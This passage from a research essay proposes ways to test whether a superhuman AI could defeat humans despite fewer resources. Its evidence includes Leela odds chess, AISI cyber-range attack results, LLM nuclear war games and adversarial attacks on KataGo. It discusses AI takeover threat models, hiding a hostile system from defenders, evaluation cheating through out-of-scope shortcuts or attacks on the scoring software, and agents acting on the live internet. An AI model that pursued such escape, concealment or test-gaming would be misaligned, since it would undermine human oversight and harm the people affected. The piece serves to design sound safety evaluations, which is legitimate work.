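Suppose an engine playing without its queen must choose between exchanging rooks and attacking recklessly. If it exchanges rooks, a human opponent will win 95% of the time. If it attacks, it will lose quickly to the one correct defence, but the opponent will miss that defence 40% of the time and lose. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates both moves as losing, and may choose the exchange because it loses more slowly. That gives it at most a 5% chance of winning, compared with 40% for the attack.

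Programmers can correct for this with a setting called contempt. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes it as telling the engine that its opponent is, say, 400 Elo points weaker and asking for its best winning chances against such a player. Sadler says that in odds games, keeping the tension matters much more than finding the best move, and the engine often has to give up another pawn or two to maintain it.

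Volunteers have used this idea to build bots from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and anyone can play them on Lichess. At first the bots relied on contempt alone, and Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the queen-odds bot at about 1800 on the site's rating scale in games of moderate length. The underlying networks had never learned to play with so many pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the networks did especially badly without bishops, playing as if the bishops were still on the board.

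The volunteers then trained new networks for odds games. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each new network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically played by an ordinary Leela network against one that imitates people. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of these games, adds in the same discussion that the two players never swapped sides. Each new network therefore learned to play odds chess for one side and to expect human mistakes from the other.

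*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that Leela played odds games better when it examined more positions before each move, but only up to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, it began to play like an ordinary engine again and got worse results, because it found more good replies for its opponent, including ones the opponent would never have seen. The solution was to stop updating Leela's estimate of the opponent's replies after a certain point, so that further search still assumed a fallible human. At queen odds with 800 positions per move, this raised Leela's win rate from 35% to 58%, and the bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

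By the end of 2024, the queen-odds bot was performing at a rating between 2000 and 2700 on Lichess, depending on the speed of the games. titotal's Lichess rating in the slower games was 1600. The formula gives a player with that rating an expected score of 9% against an opponent rated 2000, which is almost the reverse of titotal's result against Stockfish.

titotal's general point survives, because no engine can win with a bare king. But the experiment badly underestimated how far skill could go, since it used a system that nobody had prepared for the task. A poor result from an untrained system gives only a lower limit on the handicap that a trained one could overcome. (The benefit isn't confined to human opponents. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that the weaker army should avoid even exchanges against anyone, because 8 points against 9 is better than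 4 against 5.)

### Leela against grandmasters

The improvement is visible in Leela's matches at knight odds:

| Date | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3½–4½ |
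| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |

Navara played against the version without a specialised network. The unofficial match with Lenderman was an early trial of the specialised network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) contrasts that match with the record of an older engine, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at the same odds and speed.

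Benjamin was IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won the first two games against Leela by steering for closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a known weakness of engines, according to VnExpress' Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. He also took draws in several games where he was ahead, so the close score probably overstates how well Leela played.

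Nakamura, who was ranked second in the world, won the first game, drew two and lost 13. The Spectator remarked that two points out of 16 against a top engine would be an achievement even without the extra knight. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, says that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win. Nakamura talked throughout, had planned to play only three games, and seems to have resigned some games early because he only wanted one more win. Kaufman thinks a serious effort might have cut the loss to 13–3.

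Nakamura later played Leela at rook odds, also at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds, and lost by 9½ to 4½. The two matches follow the model procedure on a small scale, with the same player at the same speed under two handicaps. Leela's 14–2 score at knight odds corresponds to an advantage of 338 Elo points, and its 9½–4½ score at rook odds corresponds to 130, so giving a rook instead of a knight reduced its advantage by about 210 points. The estimate is rough because Nakamura had the first move in eight of the 14 rook-odds games and Leela had better hardware by then.

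Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela started without its queen and the player without a knight. With three minutes each and no extra time per move, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added a second per move. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong was behind after his first day but won 20 to 14 after several more days. Nobody else reached an even score in more than 400 games at that speed. A second challenge, with Leela missing both knights, opened on 21 March, and Kaufman predicted that only another player of about Xiong's class would win it.

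Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, which looks back over the project's first two years, expresses doubt that anyone had expected results like these. Although this is a recollection and not a forecast recorded beforehand, it suggests that people who knew chess and engines very well had underestimated how large a disadvantage skill could overcome.

### Thirty-one games in Jerusalem

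People make silly mistakes in blitz, so blitz games are a poor guide to how well they play with time to think. On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the bots. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela still played at blitz speed, on home computers that handled up to 12 games at once. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and took precautions against cheating.

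Leela gave rook odds in 31 of the 38 games, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%. To turn a score *s* into a rating difference, we can solve the Elo formula for D:

D = 400 log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 400 log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

Leela's opponents had an average rating of 2166, and its score against them gives it a performance rating of 2166 + 155 = 2321. A player with that rating would be expected to make the same score against the same opponents. The figure also estimates the break-even point, since a player rated 2321 should score half the points against Leela at rook odds.

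With only 31 games, the margin of error runs from roughly 2220 to 2460. The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range. Many of the players were teenagers, whose ratings tend to lag behind their strength, and the project's own estimate of the break-even point is about 2400.

The results also fit the formula badly. In the 17 games against titled players, who averaged about 2290, a true rating of 2321 would have given Leela 55% of the points, but it scored 68%. In the other 14 games, against players averaging about 2020, the same rating would have given it 85%, but it scored 75%. Some of this may be chance, but the Leela Chess Zero project has seen the pattern before. The bot treats every opponent as good enough to break even at the given odds, so it lets weaker players repeat moves for a draw when it could have played on and beaten them.

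Nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90% or more. Leela mostly won through complicated tactics that a master can usually see with enough time. Kaufman (2026) says in *Queen for Knight challenge* that people generally lose odds games partly through blunders and partly because Leela outplays them, and that at full queen odds they usually make at least one fairly obvious blunder.

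Anyone who had followed the bots could have described Leela's strategy beforehand, which is to keep the pieces on the board, complicate the position and wait for a mistake. Players who knew this still lost most of the time, because each position was too hard for them. The prediction that skill can overcome a handicap can therefore be right even when the prediction of unforeseeable means is wrong, at least if testers judge whether the strategy was foreseeable and not each move.

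### What time to think is worth

Leela did much better at rook odds in blitz than in Jerusalem. In 59 games against players from the world's top 50, mostly at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. It scored 75% against opponents with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero concludes that people play rook-odds games about 600 points better at the slow speed than at the fast one. Estimates of this gap for ordinary chess are usually around 500 points.

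In a game of 60 moves, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move gives each player 5 minutes, and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move gives each player two hours. The players in Jerusalem therefore had about 24 times as long. After the Nakamura match, Kaufman had estimated that tripling a player's time is worth roughly 200 Elo points. On that estimate, 24 times as long should be worth about 580 points, which agrees well with the result from Jerusalem.

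The agreement may be partly luck, because the two groups of players were completely different. If we use only the titled players in Jerusalem, against whom Leela performed at 2417, the difference shrinks to about 490 points. A better test would have the same people play at both speeds, in random order.

A simple model gives one possible reason why time matters more when one side has extra pieces. Suppose a defender makes 40 critical decisions in a game and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong when hurried and a 1% chance otherwise. If one mistake loses the game, extra time cuts the chance of losing from 87% to 33%. If the defender has enough extra pieces to survive two mistakes but not a third, extra time cuts it from 32% to less than 1%.

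The model also suggests a limit to the disadvantage that skill can overcome. Leela starts every rook-odds game in a lost position, so it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Playing better can only make those mistakes more likely. Beyond some point, more skill would barely raise the break-even handicap, which would depend mainly on how often the defenders made mistakes.

The practical lesson for defenders is that delay is valuable. By Leela Chess Zero's estimates, when the bot starts a slow game without a rook instead of without a knight, the rating of the opponent it can break even with falls by about 200 points. Playing slow games instead of fast ones lowered that rating by about three times as much. A bank can add delay by holding a large transfer for a day, and a laboratory can do so by waiting for a second opinion before shipping a dangerous order.

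In Jerusalem, though, only the people had more time. A real attacker might also use a delay, and since an AI can work much faster than a person, it could gain more from an extra day than its opponents would. Testers should vary each side's time separately.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected to the 2026 challenge on the grounds that fast games prove nothing, because it is far too easy to overlook something in them. Kaufman answered that a bot's rating will be several hundred points lower at long time limits, and that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a player rated 2200 with half an hour. Kaufman is probably right about ranking handicaps. Whittington's objection matters more for the argument about AI, because a government facing a slow threat would have time to think.

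### The same procedure in other contests

Outside chess, testers could plot a system's success rate against its share of the resources, with one curve for each level of skill. Suppose AI systems run companies in a simulated market against experienced managers. The testers first measure each system's skill gap with equal starting money, then repeat the contest with the AI's money cut to a half, a quarter and so on. The results might look like this:

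| AI's money as a share of its opponent's | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 1/4 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 1/8 | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| 1/16 | 3% | 9% | 24% |

The first row corresponds to skill gaps of 200, 400 and 600 Elo points, with break-even shares of a half, a quarter and an eighth. Each extra 200 points therefore makes up for another halving of the money. If the effect of skill levelled off, as sceptics expect, the break-even shares would be closer together, perhaps 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3.2.

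The table also shows roughly how large a skill gap a believer has to assume. An AI that started with a millionth of its opponents' resources would be about 20 halvings behind. If the trend continued that far, the AI would need a skill gap of about 4,000 points to break even, much more than the gap between titotal and Stockfish. However, a trend measured over four halvings can't be trusted to hold for 20.

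Testers should publish the whole curve, not just the break-even point. System C breaks even with an eighth of the money, but it wins 97% of the time only when the money is equal. An AI that expected people to shut it down after one failure might not attempt anything with only a 50% chance of success. The people defending against it could hardly accept odds of three to one in their favour.

To save effort, testers can increase the handicap each time the system wins and reduce it each time it loses, so that most contests take place near the break-even point. This works only if neither side changes during the testing. If the managers are learning the system's habits, the break-even point will move.

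The choice of resource also matters. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from games on Lichess, had little chess experience and reported beating Leela on about the tenth attempt when it was missing both bishops and both knights. The same reader expected to lose if Leela were missing its queen and a knight instead, which is about the same amount of material. That would leave Leela with five strong pieces rather than three, and so many more ways to create threats. Similarly, a system with little money but many possible uses for it could be more dangerous than a richer one with few options.

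Kaufman and his colleagues no longer use the usual piece values for the starting position. They used the results of games to value a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, with one particular pawn counted as 1. In other fields too, it seems safer to measure what a resource is worth in the contest than to infer its worth from its price.

Even a large public dataset can mislead. The bots had played over a million games by December 2025, but the players chose their own handicaps and decided when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to something harder, while people who keep losing try again, which makes Leela look better than it is. Players may also move too fast because Leela does, and resign early because the games are unrated. In one group of ratings, a single user had played more than a thousand of the games. The writer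 estimated Leela's break-even ratings by fitting curves to the data, but guessed that the results were a couple of hundred points too high. Testers can avoid most of these problems by assigning handicaps at random and fixing the number of games in advance.

### Where a chessboard misleads

Chess may understate what a skilled agent can do with few resources. A player who is a rook down can't invent a new piece or make an opponent's piece change sides, and can add to their forces only by promoting a pawn. titotal lists new technology, betrayal and secret information among the things that favour the more intelligent side in real conflicts. An AI could also turn a small amount of money into a larger one before anyone opposed it, in which case its starting resources would be a poor measure of what it had when the conflict began.

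Concealment is the most important omission. In chess, both players know that the game has started and can see every piece. A test could add concealment by not telling the defenders which of several systems is hostile, or whether any is. The testers would then plot a second set of curves to see how much further the break-even point moved.

In other ways, chess is unusually favourable to the skilled side. Leela can see all of its opponent's pieces, and losing a training game has almost no consequences because it can start another a minute later. An AI planning to seize power could practise only in simulations, against models of governments and companies that might be wrong in ways it couldn't check. A failed attempt in the real world would also warn its opponents. For the same reasons, chess handicaps are weak evidence about the limits of forecasting skill, since nobody can replay the same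 year 100,000 times.

The rules of odds chess also forbid the human player's most obvious defence, which is to consult another engine. The organisers in Jerusalem worked hard to keep other engines out, and Kaufman gives the risk of cheating as one reason for not offering prizes in slow games. With an extra rook and advice from Stockfish, even a mediocre player would probably beat Leela nearly every time. Human defenders in a real conflict would have no reason to refuse such help, so a test of the larger claim should include a version where they have their own AI systems.

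## Running exercises against prepared defenders

In a red-team exercise, one side tries to defeat another's defences under agreed rules. Armies and banks already run these exercises to find weaknesses in their defences. Testers can run one in which the human defenders have AI systems, colleagues and time to prepare. To learn whether a more skilled attacker keeps its advantage over prepared defenders, testers also need a human attacking team for comparison.

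### Why the exercise needs human attackers

Suppose the attackers have two days to steal a particular document from a copy of a company's computer network. In half the rounds the attacker is an AI system, and in the other half a team of human professionals with the same starting access and budget. The defenders don't know which they are facing. Some of them first see the network on the morning of the round, while others have had a month to repair it, AI tools and ten practice rounds. The table shows two possible outcomes. Its last row is the AI's success rate in Elo points minus the human attackers', converted in the same way as Leela's score in Jerusalem.

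| | Unprepared defenders | Prepared defenders, outcome A | Prepared defenders, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attackers succeed | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Human attackers succeed | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The AI's edge (Elo points) | 241 | 241 | 50 |

Preparation makes the AI much less successful in both outcomes. In outcome A, it hampers the human attackers just as much, so the AI keeps its full advantage over them, as someone who believes the claim would expect. In outcome B, the AI loses most of that advantage. Testers who left out the human attackers might conclude from outcome A that the defenders had learned to handle the AI, when they had only made the network harder for everyone to attack.

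The exercise needs many rounds. With 50 rounds for each combination of attackers and defenders, the gap between 50% and 20% in the rate of outcome A would be about 3.3 standard errors from zero. With 10 rounds, it would be about 1.5 standard errors, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Exercises against prepared defenders will be expensive. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, argues that tests of AI attackers now need active defenders, but that such tests cost much more to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Having a human team attack the same defenders reduces this dependence, because weak defenders would make both the human and AI attackers look good.

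RAND's own exercises had no defenders. In an earlier study, people had up to eight hours to solve "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a vulnerable computer to find hidden text. Some could consult the best chatbots of August 2025, but access made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. A person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

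It is hard to give an AI and a human team "equal resources". In two days, the AI may do work that would take humans months, but $20 would pay for only a few minutes of the human professionals' time. Testers should run the exercise with both equal time and equal money, because the first result matters to defenders worried about speed and the second to those worried about how many people can afford an attack.

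RAND's researchers also saw one AI model save time by using machines that a different model had already broken into. That would be a sensible tactic in the real world, but it ruins the comparison in an exercise, so testers have to restore every machine between rounds.

### What the defenders should have

Defenders can use AI to harden a system before an attack, to spot and investigate intruders, and to automate part of the response, according to *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI. In a case study published in July 2026, AISI described trying the hardening step on a trial version of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to search the platform and found several faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

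AI tools seem less useful so far for catching an attack under way. The security vendor Simbian tested whether several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, could find attackers in records of 105 attack procedures. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 46%, below Simbian's own pass mark of 50%, and that every model missed whole categories of attack. Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject. The models also worked without the human help they would have in a good exercise.

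The defenders should practise against an older version of the AI and then face the new one, just as Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity will have to. If a second group practises against the new version, the difference between the two groups' results shows how much of the first group's preparation carries over to the new version.

### Attacks that nobody planned for

Before the first round, the defenders and some outside experts seal their forecasts of how the attackers will get in, so that the testers can calculate a coverage rate. For each successful attack, the testers record whether it had been forecast, whether the defenders had tried to block it and whether it set off an alarm. They record these separately because a company may lose to an attack it foresaw if it couldn't afford to fix the weakness.

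Software can lengthen the list. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that has full knowledge of the network and uses language models to generate attack paths for large cyber-defence exercises. Its developers first tried two existing AI tools on a network of 46 machines and appliances from a 2025 exercise. They ran each tool three times, and every run ended after two to five and a half hours when something in the infrastructure broke. Testers should expect interruptions and decide beforehand how to count an interrupted round, so that they aren't tempted to drop the rounds whose results they don't like.

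Testers face a harder decision when an attacker wins in a way they never meant to allow. NIST, the American standards agency, considers a result invalid if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, however the model interpreted the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* similarly counts an out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, and AISI's staff read its test records by hand so that such shortcuts don't inflate the published results.

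These rules make sense for measuring ordinary skill, but here they could exclude the unforeseen wins that the testers are looking for, because a solution nobody foresaw is also one nobody intended. If testers instead accept every win, they could end up counting one in which the AI copied the answer out of the scoring software, a method that works only against a simulated company.

One useful test of whether a win should count is whether a real target would have the same weakness. If the attackers use a fault in the network's email program that the designers didn't know about, the win should count, because real companies run that program too. A win that relies on attacking the scoring software shouldn't count, though the testers should still report it. A panel can make these rulings without knowing whether the attacker was human. Systems outside the exercise must be off limits to everyone.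 The testers have to enforce this by isolating the network, because in 2026 agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

### Who decides what works?

In a tabletop war game, the players describe what they want to do and a human referee decides what happens. This is a serious problem for testing whether a superhuman strategist would win by unforeseeable means, because the referee may reject a winning plan that they don't understand. If Yudkowsky's 11th-century householder refereed a contest to cool a house, and a player submitted a drawing of an air conditioner, the referee would see a meaningless tangle of pipes and rule that the house stays hot. The air conditioner would lose to a wet cloth over the window, even though it was the best plan in the game.

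A tabletop game cannot test strong uncontainability, because a strategy can't win if the referee can't understand it. A more generous referee doesn't solve the problem, because players could then win with nonsense if they sounded confident enough. Tabletop games can still show whether an AI thinks of plans that the other players missed, as long as the referee recognises those plans as good.

Replacing the referee with a formula does not solve the problem, because whoever wrote the formula decided before the game what each move could achieve. A language model referee also has limits. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) used one to check whether AI agents had completed each task in an attack on a test network. It compared agents working entirely alone with agents that planned for themselves in stages and agents that followed an expert's plan, which is a useful way to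 measure how much an expert's foresight helps. But the referee checked an ordered chain of tasks against conditions the researchers had fixed beforehand, so an agent that reached the same goal by another route might get no credit.

A cyber range avoids much of this. It is an isolated network of computers, usually simulated, that attackers can break into without harming anyone. If an attack works, the attacker gets the data, even if no one watching can explain how. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes AISI's approach of running many virtual computers with different operating systems and ordinary commercial software, which may contain faults the range's designers don't know about. Ghanem also wanted the ranges to check whether an attack had a real effect, such as getting data out of the network, as well as whether the attacker found a hidden string.

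Ranges have limits, though. Ghanem says AISI's ranges start after the attacker already has a way in, so there are no employees to deceive. This leaves out attacks on people, where those who believe the claim expect the strangest strategies. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, gave the brain of a human gatekeeper as his example of a domain so complicated and poorly understood that superhuman moves in it would look like magic. A range also has to imitate things like factory equipment, and the imitation can do only what its programmers thought of.

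A successful attack on a range shows that the attack works, but not that experts would have dismissed it. To find out whether they would have, testers still need to run a recognition test on the attacker's plan.

### The Last Ones

The best-known range results come from AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the steps are grouped into nine milestones that testers use to score progress.

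No model had finished the range before April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported three complete runs by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Later results, all from ten attempts, followed quickly:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete runs out of 10 |
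|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives Kimi K3's score.

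Ten attempts are too few to separate these models well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least this large a share of their nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The broader trend is much clearer, because earlier models such as Opus 4.6 never finished.

The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least some small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that it was unknown whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Testing whether the model's edge survives preparation requires comparing runs with and without prepared defenders. These runs cover only the case without them, and no human team made the same ten attempts.

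AISI has long known about the gap. In February 2025 Ghanem said that the first thing he would want to check was probably whether a model could avoid a monitoring system. In July 2026 AISI still listed active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for alerts among the things its ranges lacked. It says it is building defended ranges, but its blog had announced no result from one by 26 October 2026. One reason for the delay may be that the people able to build good ranges are busy defending real networks, which is how Ghanem explained the general shortage of such ranges.

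The successful runs almost certainly followed, in outline, the paths that the designers expected. AISI describes its ranges as hosts, services and weaknesses that experts have "arranged into sequential attack chains", so a model that completes all 32 steps has followed the intended route, although it may have done individual steps in its own way. AISI did not announce any forecasts made beforehand or any winning route that surprised its staff. The results are therefore good evidence that AI attackers are becoming more skilled, but almost no evidence about whether their methods are unforeseeable.

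A range for that purpose would have no prepared path. Testers could copy a real company's network, faults included, score only whether the attacker gets the data, and ask experts who didn't build the range to forecast how the attacker will do it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) offers a starting point for adding the missing defenders. It tests an AI attacker on a range where nothing else acts, then on one where other AI agents defend and change the network during the attack. The comparison isolates the effect of an active defence. Testing human attackers under the same two conditions would show whether the defence hinders an AI more than a person.

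### War games between language models

Military strategy is closer to what people imagine when they argue about AI takeover, and researchers have mostly had to rely on games to study it. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had pairs of language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Over 21 games, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once.

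Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a nuclear move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended.

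The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline:

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Games with a deadline (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

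Payne's software contained no referee to persuade, but it did contain a formula. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, with some adjustments, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Attrition and the risk of mutual destruction pulled the other way. Still, "escalate a little further than your opponent" is a strategy that anyone could have read off the rules, and it is roughly how Claude won its open-ended games. The refusal to make concessions may also owe something to a game in which conceding loses ground. (Payne suggests that the models' training made them unwilling to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation.)

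The fixed menu also rules out an unforeseen *kind* of move, because experts who list all 30 options have a coverage rate of 100% before the game starts. The games could still show surprise about timing. In one, GPT-5.2 made restrained moves for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn before time ran out, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but still forecast something milder.

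Human generals have long lulled their enemies before attacking, so this is not an alien strategy. It also didn't require a large skill gap, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini finished 3–3 over all their games against each other. Like RandomBlue's moves, it shows that one side can badly surprise another without being much better.

Payne's method of collecting forecasts is worth copying. On the game's escalation scale, which goes up to 1,000, Claude's predictions in open-ended games missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Each model gave one prediction with high, medium or low confidence. If the models had given a probability for every option, testers could have calculated the surprisal of each move and checked whether surprisal was higher against stronger players.

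Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effects of the deadlines can't be fully separated from those of the scenarios that contained them. The bigger limitation for the claim about superhuman strategists is that no people played. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which national-security experts and language models faced the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. But aggression isn't the same as skill, and neither study shows who would win if experts and models fought each other. A fair contest would need rules that neither side's advisers had written.

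### The hole in KataGo

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from Go, where computers decide the result by rules that nobody disputes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the superhuman program that Shin and colleagues later used to judge professionals' moves. The attacking programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by tricking it into blunders. In the best-known version, the attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the stones.

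Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat top Go programs without computer help during the games. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can win this way consistently, and that the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs it had not been trained against.

This is a problem for any test that measures skill with a single number. A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so a rating based on those games alone would put the attacking program far above KataGo, which is far above every human professional. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. Elo ratings rest on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones, and a specialised attack breaks that assumption. Testers who use earlier contests to establish a skill gap should therefore use contests against many different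 opponents.

The result also fits the sceptic's prediction about preparation better than anything in chess does. With time, an AI tool and unlimited practice against the system, the human side went from an enormous disadvantage to near-certain victory. The AI that found the weakness was much worse at the game than its target, which makes titotal's suggestion that people might use a weaker AI to defeat a smarter one more plausible.

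Training KataGo against the attack didn't restore its edge. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions trained this way.

### Fragile skill, or gaps left by training?

This could mean that superhuman play is generally fragile, so that a determined opponent can always find some trick. It could also mean that programs which learn mainly by playing against themselves have a particular kind of gap. Such a program trains on the positions that it and its copies tend to reach. If neither side ever builds a certain shape, training doesn't penalize a mistake about that shape, and the mistake can persist for millions of games.

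The attack also worked on other Go programs, which favours the second reading because programs trained in similar ways are likely to share a gap. Chess favours it too, since Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions, but nobody seems to have found a way for people to beat it reliably with equal material. But extra training didn't fix KataGo's weakness, which points the other way because a single gap in its training should have been easy to fill. On balance, the evidence shows that this kind of training leaves gaps that are hard to close, but not that every superhuman system must have one.

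Yudkowsky ran into a milder version of the problem in 2016. He wrote an essay on AlphaGo after its second win over Lee Sedol and posted it while the program was winning the third game. He argued that thinking you could spot AlphaGo's mistakes was like thinking you could see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. In game 4, after Lee's move 78, AlphaGo played a series of moves that looked bad and were in fact bad, and it lost the game.

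Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had surprised him and at least partly invalidated the essay. He called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs" and used the term "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat. He thought this window might be wider than he had supposed. He also expected that in a few years debugged Go programs would be clearly superhuman. Six years later, KataGo was far stronger than any person but still in the window, at least against opponents who knew the trick.

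Believers in the claim can fairly object that KataGo did not detect that it was being studied and did not change between games, so the attackers could try millions of ideas against it. A hostile AI might hide, alter itself, or act before anyone had practised against it. Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo is perhaps a better guide to that situation. He had no copy of AlphaGo to train with, only the three games he had already lost to it, when he won the fourth game of their five-game match. He lost the fifth.

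Testers can measure how much practice matters by limiting the defenders to 10, 100 or 1,000 practice games and seeing how many games they need to find a reliable trick. They can then repeat the experiment with stronger versions of the same system. The Kasparov Window is closing if that number climbs steeply as the system improves, but if it hardly changes, more skill isn't removing the gaps. Testers should also run a separate set of rounds in which the system can learn from each defeat, as the defenders do.

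Whether a superhuman strategist would win by unforeseeable means depends partly on what the defenders do. A company whose AI escaped or turned against it would normally still have a copy of the AI, and defenders could practise against that copy for as long as the conflict left them time.

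## Testing for an edge in forecasting and persuasion

A strategist trying to outmanoeuvre governments over several years would almost certainly need forecasting and persuasion. It would have to judge in advance how elections and markets were likely to turn out and how rivals were likely to act, whereas an attacker who breaks into a computer network usually knows within minutes whether the attack worked. It would also need other people to do much of the work. Researchers have tested AI against human experts at both forecasting and persuasion.

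Unlike most sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have said what result would prove them wrong. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think AI far surpassed people in chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters little in most other work. In many areas, they argue, the main limit is "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that depends on chance and that no amount of intelligence can remove. They think trained people are already close to that limit in forecasting and persuasion.

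Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is unusually clear, though its wording leaves room for argument. They didn't say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they admitted they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, generally disagrees with them but said in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expected forecasting results to give a good idea within a year of whether the prediction was right, and to settle the question within two.

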